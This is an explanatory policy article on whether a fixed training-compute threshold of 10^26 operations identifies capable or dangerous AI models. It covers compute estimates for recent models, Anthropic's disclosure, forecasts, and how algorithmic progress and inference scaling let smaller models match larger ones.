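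There is also reason to expect the benchmark method to underestimate GPT-4.5's training compute, because it infers compute from performance and GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its size. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-4.5 more likely than not passed 10^26 operations.

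Claude Opus 4 may or may not have passed 10^26 operations. Epoch estimated in its notes that the total was likely between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, but it had almost no evidence except that Opus 4 was larger than Anthropic's Sonnet models and came out later than most of them.

Some people have suggested that xAI completed a training run of 10^27 operations. Transformer calls the claim dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 10^26. Epoch AI's overview, from the second half of 2026, still lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, though it would not include a larger run by a company that disclosed nothing.

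### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Up to GPT-4, each whole-numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the previous one. GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which was released only six months earlier.

Developers train language models in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text and picks up most of its knowledge. It learns to use that knowledge during post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and whatever led to success is strengthened. According to Epoch AI, until recently most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training.

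That changed around September 2024, when researchers found ways of training reasoning models that made additional post-training worthwhile. Epoch roughly estimates that these techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. A company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

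This explains how GPT-5 could use less compute, but OpenAI could presumably have made an even better model by applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch says OpenAI did not have time to do this. The techniques needed a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and more specially designed tasks than OpenAI had yet. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been expecting GPT-5 since November 2023.

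OpenAI was also short of chips. By You's estimate, it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 operations, the size the old pattern implied for GPT-5, would have occupied at least 200,000 of them. Transformer estimates OpenAI would have had to set aside around half its chips for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments, and You said tying up so many "would be pretty irresponsible".

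Epoch compares only the final training runs of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. Epoch puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. A threshold applied to each model separately would not reflect this difference.

The threshold could have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, which was better at coding and search. If training GPT-4.5 took 1.4 × 10^26 operations, GPT-5 would have fallen below 10^26 by using 30 per cent fewer.

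### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for safety as its models scale up, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported the statement the next day.

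McCandlish concluded from it that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress may speed up even if training runs hardly grow. In McCandlish's view, compute remains essential, but rules should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is accelerating research. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models, and that reliance on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation.

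The statement also defended Anthropic's record on the subject. The company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures but believes it trains more efficiently, so more of its models would newly come under the rules. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but said the issue had become important enough to justify it.

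This is the best evidence available about the training compute of leading models in 2026, but it is limited. McCandlish did not name any models or give a compute total for one. Anthropic releases models in several sizes, so many of the models counted in "most" could be small ones. The claim about frontier models is more significant, but it requires only that more than one of them was below the threshold.

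The statement did not set out how Anthropic counts, either. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports a later clarification from McCandlish that the figures include post-training. That settles one question and leaves others:

- If Anthropic continues training an old model and releases the result under a new name, does the total include the original training?
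- If a larger model wrote some of the training data, does any of the larger model's compute count?
- Does an 8-bit operation count as one operation, as it did under the order, or as half of a 16-bit one?

Anthropic has an interest in looking more efficient than its competitors, and nobody outside can check the claim. But the statement weakens any argument that 10^26 is enough to cover Anthropic, and the company was asking for a rule that it expected to bear more heavily on itself. It seems unlikely to have risked an outright falsehood for that. The broad claim is probably true, but backslashN's summary, that Anthropic's frontier models mostly use no more than 10^26 operations, is stronger than what McCandlish said.

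Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about the compute behind AI models, pointed out in a reply that the wording "Most of the Claude models we released this year" allows for exceptions among the top models. He thought it was consistent with totals above the threshold for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. The Opus models below the threshold were probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

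This reading is a guess by a well-informed outsider, but it fits the statement better than the idea that everything Anthropic makes is now under 10^26. It also shows how far outside estimates can be off. Nesov had previously guessed that Anthropic first trained the Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 operations, and now cut that by a factor of four. The rule of thumb reproduces both guesses, using the number of parameters active for each token:

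| | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Nesov had inferred the models' size partly from Anthropic's prices and probable profit. A smaller model should be cheaper to run, so to keep the profit plausible, Nesov had to assume that Anthropic's chips run less efficiently than previously thought when serving customers. None of these quantities is public. Changing three or four reasonable assumptions was enough to move the models from well above the order's threshold to below it.

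Nesov suggests that Anthropic might have made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling the larger model behind Mythos 5, which means training Opus 4.8 on that model's outputs. If so, Opus 4.8 would be under 10^26 by the ordinary count, but it could be over if the count included the larger model's training, as *Keep the Future Human* proposed. Epoch AI raised the same doubt in 2025 and did not resolve it.

Outsiders got one new source of evidence on the day of the disclosure, when Kaplan (2026) published a curve of the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI had published its own curve a month earlier. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training begins. Nesov took the two curves as a sign that both companies probably keep training their existing models further, although loss is not a count of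 operations. If they do, the total operations for any one release would depend heavily on where the counting starts.

Nesov expects frontier training runs to grow. He estimates that a larger Anthropic run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, will use perhaps 1.5 × 10^27 operations, or 15 times the order's threshold. He had earlier expected four times as many operations.

### Forecasts of how many models would pass

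In spring 2025, shortly after Grok-3's release, two groups forecast how many models would pass 10^26. They expected a fixed threshold to cover so many models that regulators would struggle to keep up.

Epoch AI first estimated the largest training run in each future year from the likely investment in chips, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. It assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010, and then sampled from that distribution. Its central forecast was about 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For the start of 2027, a conservative scenario gave 10 and an aggressive one 80.

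A model was notable if, for example, it set a record, attracted many citations or had very many users. Epoch counted training runs rather than products. It treated DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 more post-training.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted two public models above 10^26 in April 2025 and forecast 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 45 to 148. Epoch's central forecast reaches 80 about a year earlier. Kumar and Manning based their forecast on the total supply of compute for AI, which they assumed would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They also assumed that developers would divide the training compute among large and small models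 as they had from 2017 to 2023.

Their second model in April may well have been GPT-4.5; it cannot have been Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had not yet released. If it was GPT-4.5, the publicly known models with a good claim to have passed 10^26 by the end of 2025 were Grok-3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and perhaps Claude Opus 4, compared with a forecast of 10.

Part of the shortfall is due to missing information. Google has not said how much compute it used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counts leave out models whose compute nobody can estimate. But part of it seems to be that fewer models passed the threshold. OpenAI chose a smaller run for GPT-5, and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were below 10^26 operations. If Nesov is right that companies keep extending old training runs, several releases may also count as a single model under Epoch's rules.

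Epoch's forecasts could not easily have allowed for this. Epoch said it lacked the evidence to model how better algorithms would affect the size of training runs, and it called the effect of reasoning models on the trend an open question. It also found that its figures for the early years depended heavily on how many developers would train models within a factor of ten of the largest. If a few companies used their chips for something else, the forecast for 2026 and 2027 could therefore be off by much more than the one for 2030.

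However, Epoch AI (2026) reported in November that training compute for frontier language models had been growing fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, growth from Grok 4 would have led to a run of about 5 × 10^27 operations by December 2026, ten times the largest publicly identified run. The growth rate is a six-year average, though, which can hide a recent pause. According to Transformer, You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 operations until 2027.

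No public tally exists for the end of 2026, so nobody can properly check Epoch's forecast of 30. The true number is probably lower, and 10 to 30 seems the best guess. For several companies, $139 million is no longer a large amount to spend on a model, and some have surely passed 10^26 operations without announcing it. Kumar and Manning's forecast covers two more years and could still be right if the delayed larger training runs go ahead.

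## Whether training compute indicates danger

The case for using a count of operations to decide which companies must report needs four premises:

1. More training compute gives a model more general capability.
2. More general capability brings more dangerous capability.
3. The link between compute and danger is tight enough to separate models that need attention from models that do not.
4. Sorting errors are tolerable, because crossing the threshold only obliges a company to report.

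Researchers disagree about whether training compute indicates danger. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three camps. Some people favour compute thresholds if governments run them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only alongside other measures.

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends the approach but calls compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss (how badly a model predicts text), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected the steps, compute and risk would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, which is much weaker than any single step. The 0.8 is an invented figure,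 since nobody has good data on the link between capability and risk.

### Compute and general capability

The usual evidence that more compute makes a model better comes from scaling laws. These are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, and they predict loss. In the simplest one, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. A more detailed version, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, treats the size of the model and the amount of data separately:

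loss = F + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers find by fitting the formula to training runs. F is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. A company can fit the formula to cheap runs and use it to forecast the loss of an expensive run before paying for it.

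But a government wants to know whether a model can write a working exploit, and loss does not measure that. This problem is central to the best-known critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere. She argues that scaling laws have held only for loss, that results for particular skills are often unclear, and that researchers often fit the laws to fewer than 100 models. Code generation, for example, has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have scaled erratically.

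*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28 it was noisy, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse, or showed no trend. Small changes in method also affected the results. Performance on one test of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one team's experiments but went up and down in another's.

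The 39 per cent figure does not necessarily apply to frontier models. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of models, one of which had only between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, and they found with a test of yes-or-no questions that a narrow range can hide a real trend. Their result is still a good reason to measure a skill directly instead of inferring it from loss.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still describes attempts to predict skills from scale as having mixed results, but it reports that loss tracks capability well as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if the model's size or design changes. This finding is useful to a company comparing its own models but not to a regulator comparing several companies, because each company trains on its own data.

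It is also possible to leave out loss and compare compute with test scores. Epoch AI did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. Most models trained with less than 10^24 operations struggled to beat guessing. Above that, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. A selection from Epoch's data shows how loosely individual models follow the trend:

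| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), the model trained with the most compute has the highest accuracy score. But GPT-4 scored ten points lower than DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which came out a year later and used about one-sixteenth as much compute. The trend between compute and accuracy also leaves out many of the top-performing models, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch has no compute estimates for them.

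Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) conducted the largest study of the question, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the difference between models came from compute, progress shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and peculiarities of each model. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. Yet compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation among all the models, and 45 per cent among those from major developers.

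Mertens and colleagues also concluded that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, which would strongly support a threshold aimed at the largest models. That figure should be treated with caution because it comes from breaking down the scores of two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best in the earliest and latest parts of their data. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate of 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10^27, operations, roughly 30 to 60 times the figures that Epoch's work implies.

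The result depends heavily on the compute estimate. With the higher estimate, growth in compute accounts for more than 100 per cent of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. With Epoch's figures and the same relationship between compute and score, it accounts for 60 to 70 per cent. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from that outside source, and scaling was still the largest factor. That finding therefore holds, but the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is probably too high.

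More compute makes general-purpose models more capable on average, and the effect is clear when compute differs by a hundredfold or more. The study left out reasoning models. When ten were added, scale contributed less to progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

### General capability and dangerous capability

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to be more dangerous. Many useful skills, such as finding flaws in software, also have harmful uses. People also rely more heavily on a capable model, so more of them suffer if it fails. Heim and Koessler add that capable models may also be more accurate and harder to trick, and that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

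Some indirect evidence suggests that a model that is good at one thing, such as mathematics, tends to be good at others. Epoch AI compared models' scores on many benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of different kinds. But these benchmarks test general skills rather than weapons knowledge. Part of the correlation also arises because the comparison includes both old, weak models and new, strong ones, so any two skills that have improved over time will appear to be related.

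A model trained with a lot of compute need not be dangerous if its developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did with viral data. This is harder to do for general-purpose models trained on much of the web.

Hooker also objects that two models trained with the same number of operations can present different risks to society, because safety training can teach one of them to refuse harmful requests. This is true of models that people use through a company's website. The objection is weaker against the order, whose definition deliberately ignored safeguards because someone who obtained the weights could remove them.

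Risk depends on the number and skill of attackers and the defences they face, as well as on a model's capability. A model that finds software flaws can also help the people who fix them. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, a post written the day after Biden signed the order, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani argue that such tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders can repair their software before releasing it. Neither a count of operations nor a test of the model's abilities can reflect these factors, so the limitation is not specific to compute.

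Many harms don't require a large model. Hooker lists false statements presented as fact, disinformation, bias and toxic language. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but she points out that both problems appear in models far smaller than the ones the thresholds cover. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told ABC News that some widely used products affect society much more than experimental models do, whatever their size.

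Heim and Koessler agree with much of this. They would address biased hiring software through rules on hiring software, and copyright and privacy through rules for all general-purpose models. They think a compute threshold should address only large-scale harms, and that most AI regulation should not mention compute. This division is reasonable, but it helps only if someone writes the other rules.

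For general-purpose models and the most serious kinds of misuse, danger plausibly grows with capability, but the direct evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that compute raises test scores.

### Sorting models one at a time

A trend that holds on average may still be useless for judging a particular model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the US and EU rules rest on unverified assumptions, including that a threshold meaningfully separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones.

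Hooker thinks the assumption is wrong and becoming more so. She tracked the best daily score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer on a public leaderboard of models with downloadable weights. Over two years, the average of these scores rose from about 39 to 77 per cent. She also found that small models could beat a growing number of large ones. Llama 3 8B, for instance, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

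Hooker's evidence is about parameters, but the thresholds are set in operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on so much text that training it took more than twice as much compute as training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The gap in compute between a small new model and a large old one is often much narrower than the gap in size, so Hooker's comparisons make compute look like a worse guide than it is.

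The study by Mertens and colleagues does count operations and still supports her conclusion. They compared how efficiently models from major developers turned compute into test scores, after allowing for the developer and the release date. Models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. An efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations, far below even the EU threshold, could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 10^26.

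Compute also seems to be a weaker guide among large models than among small ones. Mertens and colleagues divided 122 models from major developers into two equal groups by training compute. A tenfold increase in compute raised a score of 50 per cent to about 75 per cent in the lower group but only to about 61 per cent in the upper one, which is the group that matters for a threshold of 10^26 operations. However, each group has only 61 models, and poor estimates of the largest models' compute could make the effect look smaller than it is.

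Most state-of-the-art models released between GPT-4 and September 2025 were below the order's threshold. Epoch AI wrote that month that most had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, and three times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 6.3 × 10^25 operations. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly outperform its best rivals. GPT-5 then beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less compute. According to Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure, some frontier models that year were also below 10^26 operations.

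This is strong evidence that a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations cannot identify the most capable models, let alone the most dangerous. The usual explanations are better algorithms, distillation and the compute that models use while answering (inference compute). *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing compute threshold attaches any duty to inference compute.

Narayanan and colleagues thought it unlikely that compute "or any other predetermined criterion" could predict how risky an individual model would be. But they said the reports required by the order could, taken together, give the government a better understanding of the overall risks.

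That hope was modest and sensible, but it has a limit that they did not discuss. Reports on the largest models can show how those models are changing, but not what smaller models can do, because companies that make only smaller models never submit any. They noted in the post that anyone can cheaply fine-tune a published model into something that behaves very differently, and they expected such models to escape registration.

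### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should serve as an "initial filter", so it does not have to sort models accurately. Models that cross it get a closer look, and what the developer must do depends on the results. Duties based on such a crude measure should therefore be light and provisional, though a more exact measure can justify heavier, lasting ones. Heim and Koessler would allow a few precautions based on compute alone, provided that a developer could drop them once tests showed they were unnecessary.

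Other areas of regulation also use simple thresholds to decide what needs closer scrutiny. US environmental officials begin some ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and study the site thoroughly only if it does. EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, although a user count is a weak indicator of how harmful a platform is.

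Ben Horowitz's question about a model that cures cancer concerns false positives, harmless models that cross the threshold. The order only required companies to answer questions, though Horowitz complained to his podcast audience of limits on "how much math you're allowed to do". BIS estimated that answering them would have taken one employee about eight weeks a year. Even several times as much work would not have stopped a company from developing a model that cures cancer.

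A model that understood human cells well enough to find the cure in this example might also help someone design a toxin, so a government would have good reason to ask how the company was protecting the model's weights.

According to *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024), Horowitz and his business partner Marc Andreessen argued more broadly that governments should regulate what people do with AI, not the technology, and Andreessen feared that the order would give control of the field to a cartel of large companies. In 2023 the threshold instead protected start-ups, because one that could not afford 10^26 operations had no model to report. That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $139 million when Biden signed the order would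 cost about $9 million a little over eight years later.

False positives also take up officials' time. Cohere warned that regulators might focus on models above the threshold that are no riskier than those below it. This problem would grow with the number of models above the threshold. If Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 proved right, an office could read all the reports but would struggle to test every model thoroughly.

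False negatives, the dangerous models that stay below the threshold, are a much bigger problem for a first filter than false positives, because closer scrutiny can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold but doesn't cover the models below it. Suppose ten models have a dangerous skill, six of them cross the threshold, and testing reveals the skill in five of those six. The system has found half of the dangerous models. Even perfect tests would find only six, because the other four would not be tested.

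The order was weaker still, because it called for the results of any tests a company had run but did not require testing. A dangerous model could therefore cross the threshold and go untested. Heim and Koessler's introduction is wrong to describe the order as requiring companies to conduct red-teaming. Their defence is a good one for a system in which crossing the threshold leads to a closer look at the model, but the order did not require that second stage.

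Two reporting provisions would have made the threshold's false negatives less serious. The order also required reports on large computing clusters, so the government would have known of most companies able to train a frontier model, including an efficient one. Under BIS's proposed rule, a single large run would have led BIS to ask about the company's dual-use foundation models generally, so a company like Anthropic, with some models above the threshold and some below, would have been in contact with BIS anyway. The remaining misses would have been models from smaller developers and models that outsiders had modified.

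A lower threshold would have covered more models. A commenter on Zvi's blog post *On the Executive Order* thought 10^26 was unreasonably high precisely because the order only required reporting. This follows from Heim and Koessler's argument that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, which implies a lower threshold for lighter ones. But the US attached a light duty to the higher threshold, 10^26, and the EU attached much heavier duties to the lower one, 10^25.

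Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would have added fairly little reporting burden. They expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, against 45 to 148 above 10^26. The lower threshold would therefore have roughly doubled the number of models to report, and it would have covered many of the frontier models that 10^26 missed. It would still have missed a dangerous model with 7 billion parameters, which might take less than 10^24 operations to train.

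### How the duty changes the answer

The claim that errors are tolerable holds for false positives (harmless models above the threshold) when the only consequence is a report. But the harm from false negatives (dangerous models below it) depends on what the government hoped to learn.

| What crossing the threshold triggers | Cost of including a harmless model | Cost of missing a dangerous model | Is compute alone good enough? |
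|---|---|---|---|
| A report on plans, security and existing tests | Paperwork | A gap in the government's information | Yes, for following the largest projects |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | An unnecessary evaluation | Nobody has to test the model | Only if other models can also be selected |
| Mandatory safeguards or permission to release | Delay, or the loss of a useful product | The model goes out without the protection | No |

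BIS wanted to count the US companies making advanced models, and the threshold was a reasonable choice for this because missing an efficient small model is a minor error in such a count. BIS also wanted warning of what adversaries might do with AI. The threshold was inadequate for that even in 2023, because the small model it missed might be the most important one.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, takes a similar position. It suggests using compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny, not to predict exactly what they can do. It argues that new capabilities will probably keep appearing where developers use the most compute, but warns that compute could become less reliable even for identifying which models to scrutinize. Google has an interest in how governments regulate large models, but the warning fits the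 evidence from 2025 and 2026.

Legislators can also reuse a threshold for a stricter duty than the one that justified it. Narayanan and colleagues noted in 2023 that the register of models might lead to licensing or legal liability. Within a year, California legislators had used 10^26 in a bill that required safety testing and that applied only to models costing at least $100 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which calls thresholds "imperfect proxies", says that obligations should be in proportion to the risk. A legislature that uses the number in a stricter law therefore needs new evidence for it, because wrongly including a useful model could delay it instead of just requiring an unnecessary form.

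The threshold also needs revising as the technology changes. LawAI, the institute behind *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, said in comments for the California report that updating might be the most important element of an AI policy. Without updates, a threshold can cover large models that have proved manageable while missing smaller ones that have become dangerous. The order let the Commerce Department revise its conditions as often as necessary, but the department's only proposal kept 10^26.

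## How models gain capability without more training compute

The order's threshold stayed at 10^26 operations, but what developers can achieve with that much compute changes every year. They find better methods and data, let finished models work longer on each question, train small models on the outputs of large ones, and give models extra training on difficult tasks. Any of these can make a model trained with less compute than the threshold as capable as one trained with more.

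### Better algorithms and data

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year. Suppose it falls threefold each year. A capability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 then takes, three years later:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 3 × 3) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

That is less than 4 per cent of the order's threshold and well under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. At the price and efficiency assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, the cost falls from $139 million to about $5 million.

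Threefold is the best-known estimate. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper that covers 2012 to 2023 and looks only at pretraining. Most newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

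Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the models within a generation share a recipe. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. This factor is very sensitive to k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

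*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with the least compute up to that point. The compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results for different scores are averaged. At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* studies a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Competitors must all use the same data, and their methods improved by a factor of only 1.6 a year.

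Anson Ho reviewed the literature on algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though he says his guess might change from day to day.

| Yearly fall in compute | Basis | Compute needed in 2026 for what took 10^26 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Small models with fixed data (Gundlach) | 2.4 × 10^25 |
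| 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | Leading models on 38 benchmarks (Ho and colleagues) | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Best guess for all training (Epoch AI) | 1 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | Most efficient models at each score (MIRI) | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The figure in the last row is hard to believe. It is about a seven-hundredth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and a rate measured over two years at modest scores may not hold for a much more capable model. But "several-fold a year" seems safe. *The Price of Progress* (2025) supports it with data on the price of running models rather than training them. After allowing for competition and cheaper chips, the paper finds that efficiency improves about threefold a year.

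Most of these estimates assume that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) disputes that. The transformer, the design modern language models use, needed about 6 times less compute than the older LSTM design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The switch to transformers and the better balance of model size and data that DeepMind demonstrated with Chinchilla could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the paper extrapolates to 10^23, so its exact figures are uncertain. If the pattern holds, small developers gain less from new methods than the headline rates imply, and it takes longer for a capability to become achievable with little compute. Better data may not follow this pattern. Ho thinks it explains much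 of the recent progress, partly because models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

Defenders of thresholds accept that models can gain capability without more training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* concedes that better algorithms may weaken the link between the number of operations and the level of risk. Epoch AI's article with Google DeepMind's policy staff says that periodic updates to the threshold could account for improvements in pretraining, if nothing else were changing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to be able to ban training above a threshold, and points out that the threshold would have to keep falling to cover the same capability. He thinks counting compute would probably no longer work at all if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

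### More compute for each answer

A trained model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it writes, and this inference compute does not add to its training total. Reasoning models use more inference compute by writing a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In repeated sampling, a model attempts the same task many times. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99 per cent.

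Repeated sampling is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. An attacker can test an exploit by running it, whereas testing a pathogen design requires a laboratory. Cyberattacks therefore seem the most likely of the dangers listed in the order to grow with inference compute.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that raising a model's limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. In its cyber tests, each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount, so hard tasks quickly become expensive. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system, and found no point at which extra inference compute stopped helping. According to The Decoder's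 *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, newer models gained more than older ones, but on a medical benchmark every model stopped improving within the standard limit.

This takes far less compute than training. A model with 400 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^18 operations to write 10 million tokens, less than a ten-millionth of the order's threshold. At the speed assumed earlier for training on H100s, this would take under six chip-hours and cost about $11. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the real cost could be many times higher, but an individual could still afford it.

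Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this "threatens to break this entire approach" of regulating models by training compute. He offers a rule of thumb, counted in factors of ten:

effective scale = factors of ten in pretraining + 0.7 × extra factors of ten in inference

If a model trained with 10^24 operations, 1 per cent of the order's threshold, is given 10,000 times the usual inference compute, its effective scale as a power of ten is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It should therefore perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold.

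Ord thinks there are limits to how far extra inference compute can improve a weak model. Many techniques plateau, and someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. Getting past a plateau takes substantial research, but companies were doing that research quickly when he wrote. OpenAI had shown that its o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

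Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, give a lower limit on how much training compute inference can replace. For most skills, they estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, after which the gains level off. The gains continue only in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. On these figures, Ord's example model would perform most tasks like a model trained with about 10^26 operations instead of 10^27. The estimates rest mainly on a 2023 analysis that predates reasoning models, and AISI's cyber results suggest that at least some of the plateaus have since moved.

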